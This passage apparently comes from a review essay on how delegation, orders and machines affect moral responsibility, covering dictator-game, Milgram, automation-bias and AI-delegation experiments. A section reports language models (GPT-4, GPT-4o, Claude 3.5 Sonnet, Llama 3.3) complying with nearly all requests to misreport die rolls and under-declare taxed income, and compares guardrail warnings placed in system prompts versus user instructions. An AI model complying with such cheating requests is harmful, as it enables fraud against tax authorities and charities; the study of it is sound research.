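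The receivers weren't necessarily being fooled. When punishment was possible, 60% of delegates chose the fair split, so delegating was much kinder than taking the 9 points. Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that a person's responsibility depends on their share of the total increase in the probability of the bad outcome. Based on the choices students actually made, the chance of an unfair split was 39% before anyone moved and 40% after the dictator delegated. The delegate's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. The dictator added one of those 61 percentage points, or about 2% of the increase.

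This measure predicted punishment better than a model based on unequal payoffs or one based on intentions. But the delegating dictator received a quarter of the punishment given to the pair, far more than 2%. Receivers seem to have held it against him that he could have guaranteed a fair split and didn't. Influence doesn't fully explain blame in other settings either. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, a spokesperson sometimes announced the dictator's decision, and receivers punished the spokesperson as well as the dictator.

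Letting a die decide protected dictators less than letting another person decide, presumably because nobody else had acted. But dictators who used the die still lost about a third fewer points than those in the same sessions who chose the unfair split themselves (2.98 against 4.64). This result may not apply to software, because the die picks at random and the receivers knew its odds.

Punishment measures how responsible other people held the dictators, so it can't show how the dictators themselves felt. Better evidence comes from the 17% who delegated when nobody could punish them, though they were only six people. They would have earned more on average by choosing the unfair split themselves. Bartling and Fischbacher suggested that such people may want the money without having to see themselves as greedy, in which case they would be using the delegate as an excuse to themselves.

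### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether people treat others fairly because they care about the result or because they dislike looking unfair, to themselves or to others. Each participant who made the decision could take $6 and leave another person $1, or choose an option that gave both people $5. When the participants could see what both people would get, only 26% took the $6.

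In another version, the dictator saw his own payoffs but not the other person's. A coin toss had determined whether the $6 option left the other person with $1 or $5. He could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% of dictators didn't. When the original payoffs applied, 63% took the $6. Dana, Weber and Kuang used the term "moral wiggle room" for the opportunity this uncertainty gives people to act selfishly.

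These dictators knew less, but they could have learned the facts at no cost. Someone who avoids the facts in order to take the money can hardly plead ignorance afterwards. If the uncertainty made them feel less responsible, it did so by giving them an excuse. An analyst who refuses to read the vendor's warning, or a manager who never asks how often the fraud software is wrong, is in much the same position.

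Dana, Weber and Kuang also tried a version with two dictators, in which the other person got $1 only if both chose selfishly. In this version, 65% of dictators made the selfish choice. Each had less influence because the other could prevent the unfair result, but either could still guarantee a fair one. An unselfish person therefore had no reason to behave differently because a second dictator was present. In a further version, the computer chose at random if the dictator took too long. Some dictators ran out of time although they seemed to have had enough, and selfish choices again became more common.

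Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the hidden-payoff result using a double-blind procedure meant to stop experimenters from linking choices to people. This weakens the explanation that dictators were only worried about the experimenter blaming them, and strengthens the explanation that they wanted to protect their self-image. The effect isn't reliable in every setting, though. In a similar experiment by Lind and colleagues, 78% of dictators looked at the payoffs, and hiding them did not significantly increase selfish choices. How easily people avoid information seems to depend a lot on how the choice is presented.

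### Under orders

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants usually knew what they were supposedly doing to the victim. In one of the best-known versions, 26 of 40 went on to the highest switch on the shock machine, marked 450 volts. In another, someone else pressed the switches while the participant did a subsidiary task, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end, though they could still have objected or walked out.

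Milgram explained obedience by an "agentic state". He argued that people who enter a hierarchy come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. They feel responsible to the authority for doing the job well, but not for what the authority tells them to do. This is close to Bandura's displacement of responsibility, but Bandura treated displacement as one of eight mechanisms of moral disengagement rather than as a general change in the person.

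Milgram's data only partly fit the idea that people who obey shift responsibility to the authority. When he asked participants to divide responsibility for the shocks, those who had obeyed gave themselves 36% and those who had defied him gave themselves 48%. He would expect that difference, but both groups gave the experimenter about the same share, 38% or 39%. The obedient participants put more on the victim instead. They also answered after the event, when someone who had just gone up to 450 volts had a strong reason to look for excuses.

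The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants obeyed because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific purpose. They point out that the experimenter's most explicit order, "You have no other choice, you must go on", worked poorly, and in Jerry Burger's partial replication nobody who received it continued. If Haslam and Reicher are right, many participants were using what Bandura called moral justification rather than handing their responsibility to someone else.

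In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) wanted a measure that didn't rely on deceiving participants or on what they were willing to admit. One participant pressed a key, which produced a tone and could give another participant a real, painful shock or cost her money. The first participant earned money for causing harm. Sometimes she chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter told her what to do. She then estimated the delay between the key press and the tone.

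People usually perceive the delay between a movement and its effect as shorter when they move voluntarily than when something else moves them, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain. Psychologists call this intentional binding and use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) reports that in earlier work the perceived delay averaged 367 milliseconds when participants chose freely and 426 when they followed orders. Those participants also rated themselves as less responsible when following orders.

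A time estimate can't show whether someone felt guilty, let alone whether she was responsible. It may not be specific to agency either, since Marc Buehner found that people also perceive a shorter delay when a machine presses the button, provided they believe the press causes the effect. The experiment also doesn't show that a weaker sense of agency makes people do more harm, because somebody else decided how many shocks to give in the ordered trials. Patrick Haggard, who worked on the study, told Discover in *Milgram Revisited* that science can clarify how minds work but society must choose its rules through law.

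The 2018 experiment also examined the person giving the orders. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. On average, they rated their responsibility at 89% as agents choosing freely, 41% as agents following orders, and 81.5% as commanders. Commanders' time estimates, however, were almost the same whether they gave orders or only watched (477 and 475 milliseconds), and Caspar and colleagues concluded that neither the commander nor the agent following orders had felt agency for the shock. The ratings suggest that commanders knew the decision was theirs. Their time estimates may have shown no effect because they hadn't pressed a key, rather than because they felt no responsibility.

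The agents' 41% is harder to interpret. They knew what the key would do, so ignorance can't explain it. They had lost influence over which key to press, so a somewhat lower rating was accurate. But they could also have used the order as an excuse, and the rating doesn't separate that from their actual loss of influence. To do that, the researchers would also have had to find out whether each agent thought she could refuse.

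## Do people behave less honestly when a machine acts for them?

The student delegates in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment could take the blame for an unfair split or refuse to make one. Nobody can punish software, and it usually follows its settings. People might therefore behave worse through a machine, because no one will refuse their instructions, or better, because they are the only ones left to blame.

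*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants could earn small sums by lying, or by getting a machine or another person to lie for them.

### Ten rolls of a die

Most of the experiments used the die-roll task, a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls on a computer screen, reported each number and earned one US cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. People tend to be more honest in this version than when they roll a real die in private. Although the stakes are small, the task predicts behaviour such as dodging fares on public transport.

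In the first study, one group of participants reported the rolls themselves. Three other groups had to leave the reporting to a machine, and each group instructed it in a different way.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each number | about 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
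| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became less specific. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to tell the machine to report, say, a six when the die shows a one, which is hard to mistake for anything but a lie. With the dial, she asks for profit and leaves the method to the machine. Köbis and colleagues think this spares her some of the discomfort of seeing herself as dishonest. One of their examples from business is a rental-pricing program marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", which a landlord can use without ever asking anyone to fix prices. The US Justice Department sued the program's maker.

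In a second study, of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and they cheated at almost the same rates as the people who had no choice. The share who used the machine was about the same whichever of the three they were offered, although the researchers had expected the vaguer ones to attract more users. Those who delegated to a vaguer machine did cheat more.

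### Is it the machine or the vagueness?

All three delegating groups used a machine, so the machine alone can't explain why people cheated more with the dial than with the rules. Vagueness might, but the scoring probably exaggerates its effect. The researchers counted a participant as honest only if she chose the "maximize accuracy" end of the dial, and as cheating at the other six positions. Someone who set the dial at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven, or 86% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate they found. (Choosing a training set at random would have given 67%, well above the actual figure of about 50%.)

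This doesn't mean that participants chose at random. Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they relabelled the ends of the dial and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. But a middle setting inflates the reports whatever the participant meant by it, and some people may have thought accuracy and profit were both legitimate aims and chosen a setting between them. The experimenters can't tell from a middle setting alone whether a participant meant to cheat. Zoe Rahwan described the same problem with logs in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, where she said that a log might show a user asking an AI to "maximize my profit" without showing whether the user had an innocent goal or was covertly telling it to cheat.

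In the same interview, Nils Köbis described a follow-up study led by Neele Engelmann. Explaining how the system worked did not reduce unethical use, which suggests that confusion was not the main cause. Calling a setting "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize profit" did reduce it. The new label takes away an excuse, but it also makes the setting's meaning clearer.

Vagueness can't explain the fall from 95% to 75% either, because the rules left the machine no discretion. The researchers did not expect this drop. Perhaps people find it easier to write a dishonest rule in advance than to look at a two and type a six, or perhaps they mind a lie less when something else reports it. The first two studies can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody in them wrote rules for a human delegate.

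In the third study, 390 people each wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a person and once for a chatbot. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, judging by what the writers said they expected the delegate to report. Köbis and colleagues found no significant difference between the requests made to the chatbot and those made to the person (P = 0.12). The study could have missed a modest difference, but it does not support the idea that people make more dishonest requests of machines than of other people.

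The vagueness explanation does not easily account for this result either. Participants writing in ordinary language could have typed just "do well for me", and the researchers had classed such instructions, like the dial and the training sets, as allowing vagueness. Yet the rate of dishonest requests was about the same as with explicit rules. One difference is that the dial and the training sets offered ready-made dishonest options, while participants writing instructions had to word the request themselves, even after watching a video of examples. People may feel less responsible for choosing a dishonest option than for writing a dishonest request, even when they could word the request vaguely.

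Some of the writers may have asked for cheating indirectly. Independent raters thought that 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, mainly because they saw requests for partial cheating in 25% of them. The writers themselves reported asking for partial cheating in 10%. Either the raters read too much into clumsy wording or the writers understated what they wanted.

A clearer test would have people use the same dial to instruct a human assistant. If they cheated as much as they did with the machine, the machine would matter mainly because it takes instructions through a dial, and people rarely instruct each other that way.

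For the fourth study, Köbis and colleagues replaced the die with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time the researchers did find a difference, as people intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a human delegate 85.0%. Independent raters detected no difference in the instructions themselves. The researchers had excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited because their instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task. This two-percentage-point gap could cost a tax authority a lot of money, but it is small compared with the differences between the ways of instructing a machine.

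The difference between human and machine delegates may be larger when people choose a delegate than when they instruct one. In a supplementary experiment, principals picked a delegate after seeing its past die-roll reports, so they could choose a dishonest one without having to ask it to cheat. They preferred dishonest delegates of both kinds, but they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

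### When the delegate refuses

The researchers passed the die-roll instructions on to 975 people and to GPT-4. The human delegates earned five cents for every report that matched what the principal wanted, so disobeying cost them money. Even so, about half refused when a principal asked for full cheating, while GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people with those meant for machines.

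Refusal looked different in the tax game. These are the responses Köbis and colleagues recorded when a principal wanted the delegate to declare no income at all:

| Income the delegate declared | Human delegates | Machine delegates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 61% |
| Some | 39% | 4% |
| All | 35% | 35% |

People and machines were equally likely to declare everything. When they cheated, people often cheated by less than the principal had asked, while machines seldom did.

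Human delegates who refuse, or only partly comply, prevent some of the dishonesty that principals ask for. If machines replace them and refuse less often, cheating will increase even if nobody becomes more willing to request it. That increase would not require moral disengagement by principals, because their behaviour would not have changed.

The researchers also tested whether a warning message would make models refuse to cheat. Without one, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. The first message was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, the second called inaccurate reporting of die rolls a form of dishonesty, and the third was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The researchers put each message either in the system prompt,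 a set of background instructions that the user doesn't see, or at the end of the user's own instruction.

GPT-4 mostly switched to honest reports with any of the three messages, whether in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instruction. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the user's instruction. In the tax game, all three messages generally worked there, except on Llama, but the second had no significant effect in the system prompt. A user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add a ban, so someone else would have to write one for each task and attach it automatically.

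These model versions date from 2023 and 2024, and models released in 2026 may not comply at the same rates. The first two studies are less likely to go out of date in this way, because they used simple programs instead of language models and measured what people asked for.

### Delegating a choice with nothing to gain

Experiments on cheating for money mix two possible motives for delegating, profit and the wish to avoid feeling responsible. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, removed the profit motive by asking people to choose between two real donations, neither of which affected their own pay. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out the choices of about one participant in ten. If a participant did nothing, $5 would go to a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria. The alternative was $7 to give vitamin A to seven children.

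Before choosing, participants in one group could pass the decision to another participant, and those in the other group could pass it to an AI. In both cases, they would never learn which donation went ahead. Participants delegated to the AI more often than to a person, even though earlier research had found that people dislike machines making moral decisions. Among 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In a second study with larger German and American samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. A further experiment ruled out the explanation that people didn't want to burden a stranger. Telling participants that the stranger had already decided, and would have nothing more to do, made almost no difference.

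The AI was a neural network that Hüholt and Szech had trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated people like the human delegates. Participants did not know this. In the first study, those who delegated explained why in their own words. Of those who chose the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who chose a person.

People who delegated to the AI mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility much less often (13 of 68, or 19%) than people who delegated to another person (12 of 27, or 44%). But about 400 people had each kind of delegate available, so the number who openly wanted to be rid of the responsibility was almost the same in both groups. The percentage was lower for the AI because it attracted additional people, who gave other reasons. The lower percentage therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that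 people use machines to escape responsibility.

The second study instead asked people to choose from a list of reasons, and the AI and human groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose handing over responsibility. People chose that reason more often when the donation was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech suggest that this motive may be easier to admit when nothing depends on the decision. If so, people making a real decision may have had the same motive without reporting it.

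Participants in the second study also rated their responsibility on a five-point scale. The rating combined how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt, and whether they thought they had a moral obligation to decide. Hüholt and Szech's statistical model gives these averages:

| Available delegate | Kept the decision | Delegated it |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 3.97 | 3.21 |
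| An AI | 4.13 | 3.13 |

People who delegated the decision gave lower ratings than people who kept it, and this gap was wider when the alternative was an AI rather than a person. It was wider mostly because people who kept the decision gave higher ratings when the alternative was an AI. People who delegated to the AI gave ratings only 0.08 points lower than those who delegated to a person.

Because the researchers assigned the type of delegate at random, the fairest comparison includes everyone in each group. Weighting the averages by the share who delegated gives about 3.83 for the group offered a person and 3.85 for the group offered an AI. Offering an AI led more people to delegate without lowering the group's average rating. We would expect this if the people who took the offer already felt less responsible. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that they can't tell whether delegating made people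 feel less responsible or feeling less responsible led them to delegate.

Hüholt and Szech's evidence that people adjusted their beliefs is stronger, because it doesn't depend on comparing people who chose differently. They again assigned people at random, to make either real or hypothetical decisions, and asked them how well AI could make moral decisions. With an AI as the available delegate, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 for real decisions and 2.63 for hypothetical ones. With a human delegate, it was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech think people raised their opinion of the AI because they wanted a respectable reason to hand over a burdensome decision. This resembles the moral wiggle room that Dana, Weber and Kuang described, except that here the uncertainty concerned the delegate's ability.

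The effect is small, though, and even the highest average rating is below the middle of the scale. People facing a real choice may also have thought harder about what an AI could do. And because they gave the ratings after deciding, some may have raised their opinion of the AI to justify having used it, in which case the belief didn't cause the decision.

People delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), but they delegated to a person less often when it was real (15.9% against 20.7%). The researchers had predicted that both would rise with real consequences, as they should if people only wanted to escape a burden. Hüholt and Szech suggest that passing a moral choice to a stranger is hard to justify when it matters ("if a human decides, it should be me"). People who delegate to an AI can at least tell themselves that they have consulted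 something better.

### Sharing money through a machine

The donation experiment can't show whether people become more selfish, because participants kept nothing for themselves. Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019) examines decisions a person makes jointly with a machine or another person. In Hüholt and Szech's account of this research, sharing a decision made people more selfish to a similar degree with either partner, and Kirchkamp and Strobel found no significant difference in how responsible people felt. Whether the other party was human also made little difference with the written instructions in the die-roll study.

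Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) reached a different conclusion in a preprint, *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could involve ChatGPT if they were willing to spend much longer on the task. ChatGPT then made the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% chose to involve it, and they gave the recipient significantly less than the others did. To test whether people were treating the AI as something that could bear responsibility, the researchers also ran a version that was identical except that an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT.

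Participants decided whether to involve ChatGPT, so the ones who chose it may have been those who already planned to keep more of the money. However, Tontrup and Sprigman found that prosocial people, who generally care more about what others get, were more likely to involve the AI than self-interested people, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. If prosocial people feel worse about keeping the money, they have more use for an excuse. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. This resembles Bandura's displacement of responsibility, although participants could have formed that belief after making their choice.

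Delegating to a machine doesn't always make people more selfish. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, reported that it made people less selfish in a game where group members have to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a loss that threatens them all. Selfish players in that game put themselves at risk too, whereas a player who keeps the money in a dictator game loses nothing by it. The same paper cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they interacted with a machine as with a person. Those people were dealing with a machine rather than acting through one, so the finding may be about how people treat machines and may not apply to delegation.

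### Did anyone measure moral disengagement?

None of these experiments measured moral disengagement. Köbis and colleagues infer it, citing Bandura's theory as consistent with their results. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Rahwan called the AI a psychological buffer and compared using it to sending a drone into a shop to steal something instead of shoplifting in person. Her comparison is plausible, and 95% of those who reported their own rolls did so honestly, which suggests that most participants had a standard of honesty to disengage from.

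The other evidence about participants' feelings gives the theory less support. After the task, Köbis and colleagues asked people how guilty and how responsible they felt, and found no clear interpretation of the answers. If the dial worked by removing self-reproach, people who turned it towards profit should have felt less guilty than people who wrote dishonest rules. A question about guilt over 25 cents may be too blunt to detect that difference. In both the die-roll and the tax studies with written instructions, 74% of participants also said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. People who valued a machine mainly as cover would presumably have wanted to keep using it.

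Hüholt and Szech, Kirchkamp and Strobel, and Tontrup and Sprigman all asked participants about responsibility, which comes closer to measuring displacement. But a participant can feel less responsible because she did leave the decision to something else. That is displacement only if it spares her self-reproach, and someone who lets an AI choose between two good charities may have had nothing to reproach herself for.

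In *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*, Kırcaburun and Özdemir (2026) measured moral disengagement in a survey of 491 adults. The survey included a general eight-statement scale of the tendency to make moral excuses and a new questionnaire about unethical use of generative AI, such as putting AI-generated text into formal work with minimal changes. The two scores correlated at .42.

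Part of that correlation may come from overlap between the questionnaires, because some of the statements about AI use are themselves excuses, such as the statement that using generative AI "is different from traditional forms of misconduct or misrepresentation". Without those statements, the correlation is somewhat weaker, at .39 for questions about academic integrity and .25 for questions about using AI as a shortcut. All the answers came from the same people at the same time, so Kırcaburun and Özdemir could not establish what caused what. They argue that AI makes disengagement easier by distancing users from the ethical side of what they do. But their scale measures how readily people make excuses in general, and they had no comparison group doing the same work without AI, so high scorers might have cheated just as much with a paid ghostwriter.

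## Who feels responsible, and who is blamed, when a person oversees a machine?

Someone who delegates a task to a machine can walk away once she has given it instructions. An overseer has to stay, watch the machine and stop it when it goes wrong, so "the machine did it" ought to be a worse excuse for her. But she may have only a few seconds to step in, or only one action available. If harm happens anyway, she may think she made no difference, while other people blame her because she was at the controls.

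### One working button

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, varied how much choice overseers had and asked how responsible they felt. Their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second flight videos. In each flight, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. The video then stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could use all six. For the other groups, an AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

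The researchers only simulated the AI, and in each of the first nine flights it left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People left with one action felt less responsible than everyone else, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups with two, four and six actions. In the first nine flights, people with one action were more accurate than the other groups, which were about equally accurate.

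Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as they leave a meaningful choice. But cutting the options from six to two didn't improve people's decisions. The only restriction that made the flights safer left people a single action, and so little to decide that the AI could have acted alone. They could still reject that action, but did so in only about 3% of their decisions, probably because rejecting it would not have saved the drone.

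Felt responsibility depended on the choice people believed they had, whether or not it was real. The one-button group felt less responsible, but a real difference in responsibility can't explain the ratings, because no action in any group would have prevented the crash on the tenth flight. Those with several buttons presumably thought they had pressed the wrong one.

On the last flight, people with two or more buttons had only what Faas and colleagues call a "pseudo-choice", meaning several options but none that would help. They still felt more responsible than people with one button. This complicates the researchers' warning about pseudo-choices. They say their results support the view that such oversight is worthless, because people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. A company could make its staff feel more responsible by adding buttons that do nothing, at least if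 the staff were used to buttons that worked.

The experiment has other limits. Nobody was hurt, the participants were not trained operators, and they rated their own responsibility by responding to a single statement. Someone who disagreed with it may have meant that she didn't cause the crash, rather than that she deserved no blame. It is also unclear whether the groups differed in how responsible they held the AI. According to the abstract, they didn't, but the results section reports a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

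### Failing to look

An overseer who has working controls may still not notice when she needs to use them. Automation bias can lead her to act on a wrong recommendation without checking it (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission).

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999. Participants watched simple gauges while doing a tracking task, and an automated aid gave them directives. Of the 40 participants, 39 made errors of commission, meaning that they followed the aid when it was wrong, even though other information they could have checked contradicted it.

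We can't infer from that figure how often people miss errors in a language model's output. A person can see at a glance that a gauge contradicts a directive, but someone checking an AI's summary of a security incident may have to find and read the original logs, which can take as long as writing the summary herself. If she skips the check to save time, she may know full well that the summary could be wrong. Her employer may also have given her too little time to check. Cummings gives an extreme example from the Iraq war, when operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

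Automation bias is a failure of attention and doesn't require moral disengagement. The people watching gauges were harming no one and had no obvious moral standard to evade, yet nearly all of them made the error.

But people have some control over their attention. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. These participants made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. If people look more carefully when they expect to explain themselves, at least some of those who fail to look could have done better, and they can be negligent without being morally disengaged.

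A person can later start making excuses for the same lapse. Suppose the health insurer's analyst closes an alert because she noticed the rating "harmless" but not the unfamiliar laptop. A colleague points this out the next day, so she now knows that the rating distracts her from the evidence. If she believes she ought to check but keeps closing alerts unread, telling herself that the tool is nearly always right, she has begun to disengage morally.

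An analyst who has already decided that any mistake will be the vendor's fault also has less reason to look closely, so she will probably miss more. Someone who saw the laptop and closed the alert anyway can later claim automation bias, because it sounds like something that could happen to anyone.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries that military commanders will use AI as an excuse to give up their own judgement. He thinks fear of faster rivals makes this more likely, because hesitation starts to look like a weakness. This is a warning rather than a finding, but a commander who sees hesitation that way has a moral justification for not checking the AI's output.

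### The moral buffer

The equipment may make such excuses easier. Cummings argued that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", a form of distancing that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. She distinguished the buffer, which is a feature of the equipment or procedure, from Bandura's moral disengagement, which is something a person does and which the buffer can make easier. One of her examples is a missile that an operator can redirect in flight from more than 1,000 miles away, using a screen that resembles a video game.

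She had little direct evidence about screens. She cited Milgram's finding that people refused more often when they could see the victim, and the military historian Dave Grossman's claim that soldiers often refuse to kill at close quarters but hardly ever refuse to fire from far away. However, Milgram's participants weren't using a computer, and a soldier firing from a distance is also safer.

The drone experiment suggests that distance is only part of the explanation. All participants watched the same kind of video on the same kind of screen, but how responsible they felt depended on how many buttons worked. A buffer created by distance might need a different remedy from one created by having no choice. Showing the operator the victim would reduce the distance, but it wouldn't give a choice to an overseer with only one working button, and it might upset her.

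Cummings also suggested that responsibility might diffuse to the computer as if it were one more member of the group. If so, researchers should find that an AI teammate makes people feel less responsible, much as a human colleague does.

### Sharing responsibility with an AI teammate

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people are assigned more responsibility for a team's error when their teammate is an AI than when it is a human. They ran four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a team of two who processed bank loans, and learned that an internal investigation had held the team responsible for an error. The story didn't show which member had caused it. Participants then used sliders to divide the responsibility between the two, where 100 meant that the person was fully responsible and the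 teammate not at all.

| Person judged | The team's error | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Discrimination against applicants | 48 | 41 |
| An employee | Falsified financial information | about 65 | 51 |
| An employee | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| The participant | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 59 | 48 |
| An employee called Jo | Discrimination against applicants | 64 | 55 |
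| The participant | Discrimination against applicants | 56 | 45 |

People assigned the human between 7 and about 14 more points of responsibility when the teammate was an AI, even when judging themselves. This is surprising if one expects people to use any available excuse. Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as tightly constrained and the human as free to question or overrule it. In the study testing this explanation, perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their division.

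These results are only partial evidence against Cummings's suggestion. In every row, the AI received between about a third and a half of the responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues also compared an AI teammate with a human one, and had no group of people working alone. A loan officer may feel more responsible when a bank replaces their human colleague with an AI, but an officer who used to work alone might feel less responsible when given one.

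The sliders also let participants blame only two parties, so anyone who blamed the bank's managers or the software vendor could not say so. Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split the reasonable answer, since nothing in the story pointed to either teammate, but that assumes an AI can bear half of the moral responsibility. Participants seem to have disagreed about this. In the case of the falsified information, their answers varied roughly twice as much with an AI teammate as with a human one, so the averages combine a wide range of opinions.

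Every case was imaginary, and participants faced no consequences for taking the blame on a slider. An employee who expects to lose her job may be less willing to accept it. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, which would have meant publicly committing to their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. Without that commitment, there is more room to select favourable results, although the same effect appeared in all four studies.

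### Seeing a mind in the machine

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident doctors a place in the first round of Covid vaccinations, while some administrators and remote workers got one. Its leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". Some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them".

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. In one experiment, 101 people read about a video company whose AI had shown violent cartoons to a three-year-old. Half were told that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI and four human parties.

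| Party | Ordinary AI | "Tony" |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| The company's AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| The programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| The company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| The government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The AI received more of the blame when it was Tony than when it was an ordinary AI, and the company received less. But the differences were small, and they were statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction and is easier to pass. Tony also received less than half as much blame as the company. The management team come closest to being overseers, because they and the algorithm together made the final decisions on which videos were safe. They received the largest share of the blame in both versions, and Tony's personality barely changed it.

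It is also uncertain whether Tony protected the company from blame. When shares of blame have to add up to 100%, people can only blame the AI more by blaming someone else less. In another of Joo's experiments, people rated each party's fault separately, which removed that constraint. They again blamed an AI described as a tall 30-year-old man with a dog more than an AI with no description, but they didn't blame anyone else significantly less.

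Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* that people react less strongly to an unethical decision by an AI than to the same decision by a human, because they see the AI as less able to intend and feel. As part of a remedy, they propose making AI seem more human. That might make people angrier about a discriminatory hiring program but, if Joo's percentages are a guide, it might also direct some of the anger away from the company that runs the program.

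### Easier on oneself

People may also hold a machine more or less responsible depending on whom they want to excuse. In the first study in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023), 391 people imagined a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian after its owner had chosen an "assertive" driving style. Participants judged the owner slightly less harshly when they imagined themselves as the owner than when the owner was someone called Alex. They also rated the car as more capable, for example at sensing its surroundings, when it was their own.

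A second study, with 587 people, tested this more directly. Some participants imagined that they or a person called Riley had $10 to share with a stranger and kept $8 after consulting Delphi, a real AI program that gave moral verdicts. A change as minor as a capital letter in the question could reverse Delphi's verdict on the same split, so the researchers could use real answers both for and against it. Each participant rated the choice from −50 (worst) to 50 (best), once after Delphi had approved it and once after Delphi had called it unethical.

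| Delphi's verdict on the $8/$2 split | Participants judging themselves | Participants judging Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

When Delphi approved of the split, people judged themselves more leniently and Riley more harshly. If the approval had simply persuaded them that the split was fair, they should have judged Riley more leniently too. Dong and Bocian think that people transferred some responsibility to Delphi, but only in their own case. This would be the clearest sign in these studies of displacement being used as an excuse, although the researchers didn't ask anyone in this study how responsible Delphi was. When Delphi called the split unethical, people judged themselves more harshly than Riley, so an AI adviser's judgment can also remove an excuse.

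The study had no human adviser for comparison, and a friend who said keeping $8 was fine might have had the same effect. Participants also hadn't chosen the selfish split or kept any money, and some may have been judging a decision they would never have made.

### The moral crumple zone

After a real accident, outsiders often judge the overseer before anyone knows what happened. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that they tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the machine. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

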